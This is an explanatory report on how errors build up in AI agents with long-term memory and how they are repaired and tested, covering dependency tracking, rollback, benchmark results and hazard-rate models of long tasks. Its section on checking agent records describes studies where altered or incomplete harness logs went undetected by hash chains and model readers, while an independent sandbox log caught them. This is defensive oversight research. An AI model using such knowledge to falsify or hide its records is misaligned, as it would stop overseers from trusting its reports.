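### Three repairs compared

The clerk's quickest repair is to delete the Kassel note. The agent must then look up the address for its next return and will probably find Hamburg. But the deadline rule is still in memory, so that return will arrive a day late, and the waiting order will still go to Kassel. The agent may also relearn the address from the email or from the record of the delivered box, just as bad lessons can reappear after deletion.

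Restoring the copy of the memory from day 2 removes all three wrong notes, even if nobody has worked out how they are connected. It also removes the 337 other notes from those 17 days. The agent could rewrite them from the raw record, but it would have to reread 17 days of it and might misread the email again. *MemShift* (2026) points out that *build systems*, the programs that reassemble software after a change, can safely discard and rebuild files because the same inputs always give the same result. A language model may write different notes from the same record.

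The restored agent has also forgotten that it sent a box on day 8. If its task list still shows that return as open, it may book another courier. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a restored agent words repeated requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats them as new and may, for example, make a payment twice.

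The most precise repair is to withdraw the Kassel note and everything that depends only on it. The harness follows the links and withdraws the next-day note, the deadline rule and the waiting order. It keeps the customs note because the contract supports it. The agent then works out the withdrawn items again from the Hamburg address and leaves the other notes unchanged.

| Repair on day 20 | Needed in advance | Wrong items still in use | Good notes lost |
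|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the Kassel note | A store that people can edit | Two notes and the waiting order | None |
| Restore the day-2 copy | A dated copy of the whole store | The waiting order | 337 |
| Withdraw the note and what rests on it | Links between notes, sources and orders | None, if the links are complete | None, if the links are correct |

Each entry needs a few extra fields to make these repairs possible.

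| Field | Value for the Kassel note | Use on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The email of day 3 | Shows that the request covered one box |
| Time | Day 3 | Tells the clerk which copy to restore |
| Author | The agent, not the clerk | Shows that no person approved the address |
| Dependencies | The notes and orders in the diagram | Lists what to withdraw |
| Validity period | From day 3, with no end | Separates a mistake from a change |

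The validity period matters because an address that is wrong now may have been right on day 8. If Hartmann had used Kassel until day 15 and then moved, the first box would have gone to the right place, and only later uses of the address would need repair. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) proposes a similar record that also holds a confidence level and a status. Its "needs recompute" status would suit the deadline rule, and one of its link types connects a note to any pending action that relies on it.

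### Version control, logs and reasons for belief

Programmers have long used version control systems such as Git to restore old copies of their work. These systems store each change with its author, time and a short explanation, so a user can return to any earlier state or reverse a single change. However, reversing the day-3 change would have the same result as deleting the note, because Git doesn't record that the deadline rule depends on the address.

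With an append-only log, the software adds entries but never edits them, and it works out the current state from the whole sequence. A correction is a new entry that cancels the old one, so the clerk can still find out what the agent's memory contained on day 8.

The idea of withdrawing a belief along with its consequences comes from truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that such a system marks each belief IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted) and stores the justifications for it. When an assumption goes OUT, so does every belief that depends on it and has no other justification. In the example, the next-day note and the deadline rule would go OUT and the customs note would stay IN. If two beliefs contradict each other, the system uses the justifications to find the smallest set of assumptions to give up.

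*PACMI* (2026) applies this method to agents and notes that withdrawing an entry should not erase it, because Kassel is still the right answer to where the first box went. Getting the justifications is harder. In Doyle's design, the program that drew a conclusion also supplied its reasons, but a language model can write "send returns one day before the deadline" without mentioning Kassel.

*PACMI*'s benchmark provides the links in advance. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts them from conversations but sees only part of the memory store at a time. In *TRACE* (2026), one model step proposes older notes that a new observation might undermine, and another checks each against the original evidence. For example, a change of destination can invalidate an itinerary, but a mention of train travel should not. The paper acknowledges that this method may miss some hidden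 dependencies.

### How well repairs have worked

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared repairs much like those in the example. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had already changed the agent's answer and at least one other result. The agent used GPT-4o, and the researchers identified the faulty memories for each repair method. Their own method follows links the harness logged, keeps items with independent support, deletes the faulty memories and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer.

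The table shows how many cases the agent answered correctly after the repair, and how many of those a fresh copy of the agent also answered correctly when given the same request and the repaired memory. The rerun counts are calculated from two rates in the paper.

| Repair | Correct after repair | Also correct on the rerun | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories that the agent retrieved | 51 | 29 | 79% | 4.1 |
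| Clear the whole store | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 116 | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow the recorded links | 128 | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, but rerun nearly every step | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |

Deleting and clearing did badly. Following the links fixed the most answers at first, but relying on the model's judgement produced more lasting repairs. Most relapses involved outdated facts, and 78% of repaired cases of this kind failed again. Rerunning nearly everything produced the most lasting repairs but took four times as many model calls.

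The result gives little evidence of how well the method cleans up derived notes, which is the hard part of the Kassel case. The store held 143 derived memories that might have needed withdrawal, and the method withdrew none. It kept 141 because each had at least one source unaffected by the fault. One such source is enough for the method to keep a memory, even if it supports only part of that memory. The method would also keep a note saying "Hartmann's returns go to Kassel and need no customs form", because the contract supports the second half.

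On 50 other cases, most with several faulty memories, following the links fixed 68% and relying on the model's judgement fixed 26%. The researchers planted the faults themselves and ran each test once, and they warn against treating either figure as an estimate for agents in real use.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested derived material by deleting, correcting or replacing a source and then checking the summaries, stored outputs and procedures that agents had built on it. After a correction in records of tool use, 80% of the affected items were still available in Mem0 and 77% in Zep. Across six memory systems and two datasets, at least 92% of the actions that followed still relied on invalid information. None of the six systems has a function for withdrawing everything derived from a source.

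MEMOREPAIR withdraws all of it before repairing anything, which brought both figures to zero. That result was certain because the researchers gave the system a complete set of links. Replacing the withdrawn items is harder. After corrections, trying to rebuild every repairable item produced valid replacements for 49% of them in one dataset and 36% in the other. MEMOREPAIR reached 45% and 33% at 57% and 76% of the cost. An agent that withdraws notes this way may therefore have to work without many of them for a while.

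### What current products keep

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related topics. Only 27 offered any kind of rollback, although many of the searches looked for it specifically. Those 27 cover three abilities, which in the example would be restoring the notes, cancelling the waiting order and getting the delivered box back. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest. They also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. Zhao and colleagues' results, which the survey cites, are close to an exception, and Wang and colleagues published theirs two months later.

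Products differ in what they record. According to Anthropic's documentation, every change to its hosted memory stores creates a permanent version, and the version history identifies who made each change. AAIF describes the design of several other systems, and *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) examines what Mem0 and Zep do when facts conflict.

| Product | What it keeps | Effect in the Kassel case |
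|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's memory stores | Every version of each note, with the session that wrote it | The clerk can find the day-3 change and recover the earlier text |
| Notes in plain files (Claude Code, OpenClaw) | Old versions, if the user puts the files under version control | The same, with Git |
| LangGraph | Saved states of a running task, apart from long-term notes | The clerk can return a task to an earlier step |
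| Mem0 | The newest value, after overwriting or deleting the old one | Hamburg replaces Kassel, and the evidence of the mistake is gone |
| Zep | Old and new relationships, with dates | The Kassel entry ends, but the next-day note stays |
| ChatGPT | A list of saved memories that users can edit or delete | The clerk can delete the note but has to delete the old chats separately |

Zep comes closest to recording validity periods, but it works on one relationship at a time. AAIF cites a user's report that Graphiti, the software underlying Zep, can overwrite other details without keeping the old values.

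None of these features finds the deadline rule by itself, but Anthropic's harness logs each time an agent reads or writes a memory file. An operator could list the sessions that opened the address file and then check every note those sessions wrote afterwards. Those notes would include the deadline rule, along with many unrelated ones.

Ding and colleagues also ran a small trial of nine scenarios, such as a deletion request or a withdrawn permission, with 15 things for a memory system to do. A program they wrote for the trial did all 15. Three simple ways of storing the full text did 7, and a local installation of Mem0 did 3. They attribute the lower scores to missing fields, such as a log of rollbacks, that no model can reconstruct from plain text. The trial used a small model to read the memories and did not test whether adding the fields to Mem0 would close the gap.

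### Whether an outsider can check the record

Every repair so far assumes that the record is accurate, and the harness usually writes all of it. Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, read the source code of three open coding harnesses: deepagents from LangChain, pi from Earendil and dsh from DeepSeek. Both pi and dsh keep an append-only record of each session that can be replayed, and deepagents does so in part. None of the three records when a piece of information holds true, or keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software. The sample is small, and dsh reuses some of pi's code.

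*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same lead author, extended the question to 16 agent frameworks. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could use as a check, and three kept just an append-only log that the framework itself wrote.

One common safeguard is a hash chain, a series of codes that stop matching if someone edits an old entry. The researchers added one to a coding harness called aider and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. The codes matched every time because they detect only later edits. Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. When a model requested several tools at once, a harness called SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such omissions affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

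The records were still useful. Three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they read the records, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But the models were poor at noticing when the researchers had altered a record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
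| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

A second log worked much better. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent ran, kept its own log of the messages between harness and model. The researchers fixed the rules for comparing the two logs before collecting the records from GPT-5.5, and the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The second log helps because the harness cannot edit it, just as a bookkeeper cannot edit the bank statement. These were coding runs of seven minutes or less, and nobody has tried the method on weeks of memory.

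A second log could prove that the Kassel email reached the model on day 3, but not that the model wrote the deadline rule because of it. Models' own accounts of what they relied on are unreliable. In *Hearsay*, between 4% and 15% of the passages that models quoted as evidence did not appear in the material. The harness could instead link each new note to everything in the context when the model wrote it. This would miss fewer real dependencies but add many false ones, so a repair would also withdraw good notes.

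### Shipped boxes and unnoticed errors

The repairs don't bring the first box back from Kassel. Somebody has to phone the workshop and arrange another delivery, and Hartmann may already have rejected the claim. Some designs attach a compensating action to each step, such as cancelling an order that was placed, but Ding and colleagues point out that this fails when the effect is irreversible. If notes were linked to orders, the clerk could still see which shipments to follow up on. The harness also has to keep its list of completed orders when it restores old notes, or the agent may repeat those orders.

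Repair also starts only when someone notices the error. Wang and colleagues gave every method the faulty memories in advance, and Zhao and colleagues chose which sources to invalidate, so neither study shows how long a bad memory lasts before anyone finds it. In the earlier tests, checking facts before the agent stored them reduced errors but still let many through. In the example, Hartmann noticed the error only because a box was missing, and nobody would have had a reason to look if the agent had not yet used the wrong address.

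The delay also affects which repair makes sense. If the clerk had found the mistake on the evening of day 3, restoring the previous day's copy would have erased at most 19 good notes and required no links.

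## Whether short tests predict the long run, and what the cases share

Repairs like these are expensive, so a company would want to know beforehand how often an agent will need them. But few companies can test an agent for as long as they intend to use it. The table compares the nine kinds of error described so far, and the last column shows roughly how much testing it takes to expose each one.

| Case | Where the error was stored | How the damage came | What would have caught it | Test needed |
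|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded context window | The window, until the session ended | Gradually, with a sharp fall past some length in a few models | Checking each reply against every rule | One session of 10 to 25 turns |
| Rule lost in compaction | The summary | All at once | Comparing the summary with the user's messages | One session long enough to trigger compaction |
| False facts in memory | Single notes and their copies | Gradually, note by note | Comparing each note with its source | One conversation |
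| Rewritten lessons | The list of lessons | Gradually on average, all at once for single tasks | Repeating old tasks with and without the lessons | Up to 400 updates |
| Outdated facts | Notes that were once true | All at once, when the fact changed | Looking the fact up before using it | Any test in which a fact changes |
| Edited documents | The document | Mostly in large single drops | Comparing the content before and after each edit | 6 to 20 edits |
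| Account books | The ledger | Slowly at first, then faster | Matching each entry to the bank's data | Several month-ends |
| Extended code | The code | Gradually | Rerunning old tests and measuring repetition | 3 to 8 additions |
| Shops | The agent's messages and notes | One wrong conclusion, then others built on it | Checking the stock again | Weeks of simulated trading |

In several of these cases, what happens during a test matters more than how long it runs. Yue's email agent ran for weeks on a test inbox without trouble, but that inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. An afternoon of testing on a large inbox could have exposed the fault.

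In nearly all the cases, a later step relied on faulty text or files from an earlier step, and nothing in them marked the fault. The measure an operator would normally watch often stayed good. The incident number appeared in every reply, the totals in the ledger agreed, and the program passed its tests. Catching the error usually required comparing the agent's work with something it had not written, such as the user's own message or the bank's data.

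A short test can even get the direction of change wrong if it ends when performance peaks, and make a change look worth adopting. Stored lessons raised GLM 5.2's score on grid puzzles from 22% to 44%, but further updates brought it back to 22%. Software projects that adopted Cursor sped up for two months, then lost that gain, while the extra complexity remained.

### Two edits against twenty

The experiment on repeatedly edited documents is the best one for checking whether short tests predict long-run results, because Laban and colleagues scored the same 19 models after every second edit. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the score each model would have if every pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first. For GPT-5.4, that is 0.943¹⁰, or 56%.

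| Model | After 2 edits | After 6 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 91.4% | 80.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 85.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 71.6% | 48.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 83.0% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 70.9% | 49.5% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 23.9% | 14.7% | Under 1% |

The models' ranking after 2 edits closely matched their ranking after 20. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97, where 1 means an identical order, and only 10 of the 171 pairs of models changed places. Very weak models such as GPT-4o raise the correlation a little, but it is still 0.85 among the nine models, out of 19, that scored above 90% after 2 edits. Laban and colleagues write in their introduction that the early score does not predict the late one, but their figures support the milder statement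 in their results that it does not always predict it.

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are the clearest exception. They were 0.4 points apart after two edits and 16 points apart after 20. In the first round trip, GPT-5 caused a large drop, meaning a loss of at least ten points, in 15% of documents, compared with 19% for Kimi. Among documents that had not yet had a large drop, GPT-5's rate rose to 17% and then 18% in the next two round trips, while Kimi's fell to 9% and then 10%. The two models were already 11 points apart after six edits, so a test of that length would have been enough to separate them.

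The constant-rate estimate was too pessimistic for all 19 models, but the same kind of estimate would have been somewhat too optimistic for the account books, where the models had to build on their own earlier mistakes.

The effect of working conditions also barely showed after two edits. At that point, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 98.7% on documents of 6,000 tokens. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% and 72.3%. Removing irrelevant files raised its score by 0.4 points at first and by 6.3 points by the end. A company could use a test this short to choose between most models, but not to decide how long its documents can safely be.

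### A constant risk of failure

In statistics, an agent's hazard is the chance that it fails at a given moment, if it has lasted until then. If that hazard were constant, a tester could measure it in a short run and calculate the chance of failure over a longer one.

The best-known data on longer tasks come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

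The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, recalls that he had earlier proposed a constant hazard as the simplest reading of these data. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

A model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of eight-hour tasks. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task has many steps, and the agent may fail at any of them.

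Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. It adds one number, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((task length / horizon)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies the formula to an agent or a person with a horizon of four hours.

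| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The constant-hazard model therefore overestimates agents' success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Short tasks matter a great deal for the supplier agent, whose work consists of small actions that should almost never fail. Ord warns that nobody knows how long a task can be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time. A third type of curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, gives a length 20 times higher.

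OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a check from real work. In October 2026, the company estimated that agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, which would give 21% for the longer tasks. A k of 0.6 gives 31%, closer to the estimated 35%. In March, too, success fell less than a constant hazard predicts, from 23% on the shorter tasks to 13% on the longer ones, rather than to 5%. These are the company's own estimates, and the mix of work may differ between the two groups. This matters because success varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of code.

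### Why the risk seems to fall

A falling hazard does not mean that an agent becomes more careful as it works. METR's data compare success on tasks of different lengths rather than following single tasks from start to finish, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

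Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may account for part of the low k.

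The edited documents are better evidence, because Laban and colleagues followed each one through ten round trips. Among GPT-5.4's documents that had not yet suffered a large drop, the share that did so fell from 14% in the first round trip to 11% in the second and about 4% in the tenth. By the tenth, 55% of all its documents had suffered a large drop, compared with the 78% expected if the rate had stayed at 14%.

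A mixture of easy and hard documents could produce this fall without any change in the agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the documents have a 26% chance of a large drop in every round trip and the other half a 2% chance. The average risk in the first round trip is 14%, and the share with a drop after ten is

1 − (0.74¹⁰ + 0.98¹⁰) / 2 = 57%

By the tenth round trip, more than nine in ten of the documents that have not yet had a drop are easy ones, so the risk of a drop among them is just under 4%. Both results are close to GPT-5.4's.

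The design of the experiment suggests another reason. In the later round trips the models were often repeating an edit, which does less damage than making a new one. The timing for Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this explanation. Its hazard stayed near 6.5% for the first six round trips, by which point 32% of its documents had a large drop, close to the 33% expected at a constant rate. The hazard fell to between 1% and 4% in the last four. Both reasons probably apply. If the clerk keeps sending the supplier agent new kinds of request, the risk in the first few requests may be a better guide to the later ones than the average over 20.

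### Evidence that the risk rises

Two studies reach the opposite conclusion, that agents fail faster on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers ten models and 23,392 attempts at tasks in four length groups. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. The long tasks had about four times as many steps, so a constant hazard would give 33% (0.758⁴), but the model succeeded on only 22%. The paper's proposed explanation is that an agent tends to stick with a wrong hypothesis once it has formed one.

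Averaged across the ten models, success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52% on very long ones. A constant hazard would give about 34% on the long tasks, or somewhat more because the models differ. On average, the models did better than this, even though Qwen3 30B did worse.

Some of the failures on long tasks also had nothing to do with accumulated errors. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the work in 1% of the short attempts and 25% of the very long ones. These agents had little earlier work to build on, so the size of the assignment must have caused many of the failures. A tester could find that weakness in a few minutes by giving the agent a large task.

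*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) argues that common benchmarks cover only the early steps, where success rates stay fairly flat before they collapse, and that companies should expect worse results than a constant failure rate per step implies. It projects, but did not measure, success of 42% on tasks of 8 steps, 30% on tasks of 30 and 24% on tasks of 100. This decline is far slower than a constant failure rate would produce, since an agent with a 42% chance of surviving 8 steps would then have practically no chance of surviving 100. The projections probably average over models or tasks of very different reliability, which produces the same flattening as the mixture of documents. The warning about collapse rests on a separate experiment, in which agents that directed their own work could fail within 16 steps.

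### Checks that start the count again

A short test would predict the long run much better if somebody restored the agent's work to a correct state at regular intervals. Errors could then build up only from one check to the next. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical version of this idea for a model that writes a long output one token at a time. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most

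γ(L) × e^(−εL)

Here ε is the smallest chance of a fresh error at any step, so the second factor accounts for independent errors. The first factor, γ(L), is at most 1 and accounts for errors that compound. It shrinks as earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, which happens because the model continues from the text it has already written.

Majumdar then adds a perfect checker that inspects the text from time to time and replaces any faulty passage with a correct one. He proves that γ(L) is at least as large with the checker as without it. With the checker, an early error raises the risk only until the next inspection, instead of at every later position. The proof does not establish how much the checker helps, and it compares upper limits on success, so a real model could stay well below both. Real checkers are also far from perfect. The models that screened new memories for Liu and Zhao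 approved most of the unsupported ones.

Majumdar argues that checking works well for code, where nearby text usually settles whether a line is right, but badly for poetry, where a word may depend on the whole poem. The mathematics supports this contrast less than the argument suggests, because for code it guarantees only that γ(L) falls no faster than exponentially, which Majumdar notes is true of every task. Experiments support the contrast better, since Python survived 20 edits in nearly all models and prose fared worst.

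Resets also helped in the experiment on software milestones, where the leading models scored more than twice as high when they started each milestone from correct code. On the account books, the models did well in the first month, which began from the accountant's figures. If an accountant corrected the books every month, a test of one or two months might predict results for the year fairly well.

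### The sixteen-hour limit

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite contains few tasks that long. After METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, though that was more than twice as many as before. If a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks in a suite, the results cannot show at what task length it would start to fail.

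The notice describes the suite as it stood in the spring and summer. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report. The models did better on work that a program can check than on work that calls for judgement. In one test, they had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

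However, longer tasks would not make the time horizon a measure of accumulated error. METR says that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. Its tasks are self-contained, so an agent starts each one without notes or files from its earlier work. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

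Keeping a supplier register for a month falls between these categories. Each invoice takes a few minutes, so under METR's definition the job would be a short task done many times. But the clerk could not split the invoices among a thousand agents and expect the same result, because each entry depends on the notes before it. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might handle every invoice easily and still end the month with a register full of copied mistakes.

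### Steps and calendar time

At the earlier rate of 200 steps a day, the supplier agent takes about 6,000 steps a month. If each step took ten seconds, it could finish them in about 17 hours. Vending-Bench and AgingBench both compress long histories in this way. Errors that depend only on the number of notes, edits or summaries, and not on elapsed time, should appear in such a replay.

For rare large errors, a tester can save even more time by running copies of the agent side by side. To be 95% confident that an agent does something drastic less often than once in 1,000 steps, a tester needs about 3,000 steps without an incident (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Fifteen copies could cover these in one day at 200 steps each. This assumes that the risk does not depend on earlier work, so it fails for compounding errors, because a false entry from day 1 can cause damage on day 20 only if the same memory is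 still in use. In the invented example of 20 notes a day, reuse had little visible effect in the first ten days.

A replay cannot speed up events outside the agent, such as a supplier changing its terms, a customer complaining about a missing payment, or a new employee writing requests in a different style. A tester can simulate such events, as Zhou and colleagues did when they made the working tool fail halfway through, but the test then covers only the changes the tester thought of, at the rate the tester chose.

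A company could instead replay its own records, as Penrose did with a year of accounts. These contain real changes, including ones nobody would have invented, but the suppliers in them were responding to decisions a person made at the time. If the agent pays Hartmann a month late in the replay, Hartmann does not phone. The replay therefore leaves out the correction that would probably have come first in reality, as well as any harm, such as a supplier stopping deliveries.

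Some effects have appeared only over months of real use, such as the fading of Cursor's gain in speed. At Anthropic's shop, the customers changed along with the agent, because they grew tired of pressing it for discounts. The supplier agent could run beside the clerk for three months, with its payments held back, and the clerk could compare the two registers each week. This trial would include real changes in the world, but not the suppliers' reactions to the agent's mistakes. The model tested might also be out of use by the end, since Anthropic replaced the model behind its shop twice between the spring and December of 2025.
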